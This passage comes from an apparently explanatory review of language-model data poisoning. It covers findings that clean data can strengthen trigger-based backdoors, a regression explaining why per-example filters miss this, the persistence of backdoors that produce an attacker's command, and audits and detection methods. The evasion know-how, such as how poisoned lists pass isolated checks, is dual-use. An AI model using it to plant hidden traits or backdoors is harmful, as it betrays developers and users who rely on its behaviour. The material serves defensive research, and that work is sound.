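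The classifier's results suggest why filtering single examples is difficult. When choosing between clean data and the four targets, it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Such weak evidence can still add up over a whole data set. If a classifier labelled 30% of poisoned answers and 20% of clean ones "pro-UK", a sample of 1,000 poisoned answers would contain about 300 such labels, compared with 200 in a clean sample of the same size. That difference would be enough to raise suspicion about the data set, but not to decide which answers to delete.

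### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data lowers the poisoning fraction, which normally weakens an attack on a linear classifier. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made an attack stronger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers with a hidden association with German. Every prompt contained the same name, which served as the trigger. When trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts contained other names or no name, it answered in German to 72% of test prompts with the trigger name and to none of the others.

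Longer training does not explain this, because the poisoned lists alone had no effect with the same number of training steps. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Let u be the part of the hidden trait that the model attributes to the task, and w the part that it attributes to the trigger. A poisoned example has both features, so training pushes u + w towards 1. A clean example has only the task, so it pushes u towards 0. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

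n_p(1 − u − w)² + (a + q·n_c)u² + c·w²

Here a and c are penalties that keep u and w small, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. A single name is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so c is much larger than a. Setting both slopes to zero gives

n_p(1 − u − w) = (a + q·n_c)u = c·w

and therefore

w = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

An everyday prompt that contains the name but not the task shows a share w of the trait. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the results are:

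| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | q | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

Without clean examples, the model more easily learns to associate the trait with the task, and associates almost none of it with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task are inconsistent with that association, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger instead. Unrelated data does not have this effect. The experimental results were largely consistent with this, since replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero.

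The same thing happened in a small digit classifier. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, averaged over 20 runs. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%. The poison was still harmful on its own, because the classifier labelled nearly all patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 in either case.

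A filter that judges each example or batch in isolation cannot account for this interaction. If a defender trained a test model on the suspect number lists alone, the model would give no German answers. The defender would then approve the lists and create the backdoor by mixing them with clean ones.

It is unclear how common the effect is. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data constructed for the purpose. The regression does not explain why one of them, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

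Other studies differ on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more. Anthropic and its UK partners found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data there was. Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. No single poisoning fraction therefore separates safe from unsafe data for language models.

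### Checking the trained model

Defenders can also examine the trained model in case poisoned data passed every filter. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits. Direct questions about the model's preferences raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations of a model with a hidden preference that did not depend on a trigger, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished the two. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only with a trigger, because the auditor did not know the trigger.

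Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes a test by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1% of the models' initial training text, then trained the models further on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the prompts with the trigger. However, the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give that figure.

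In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by shifting the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger.

Other defenders examine how the training data affects the model instead of how the data looks. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses influence functions to find poisoned fine-tuning examples. In *GhostBusters*, also from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report a method that identifies the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without a prior description of it. An auditor who knew the trait could test the model for it, even if no filter could pick out the poisoned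 examples.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends that AI companies combine audits of the trained model with tamper-proof records of all its training data. These records would make it harder to insert data secretly, but a company could still record and train on poisoned data that had passed its checks.
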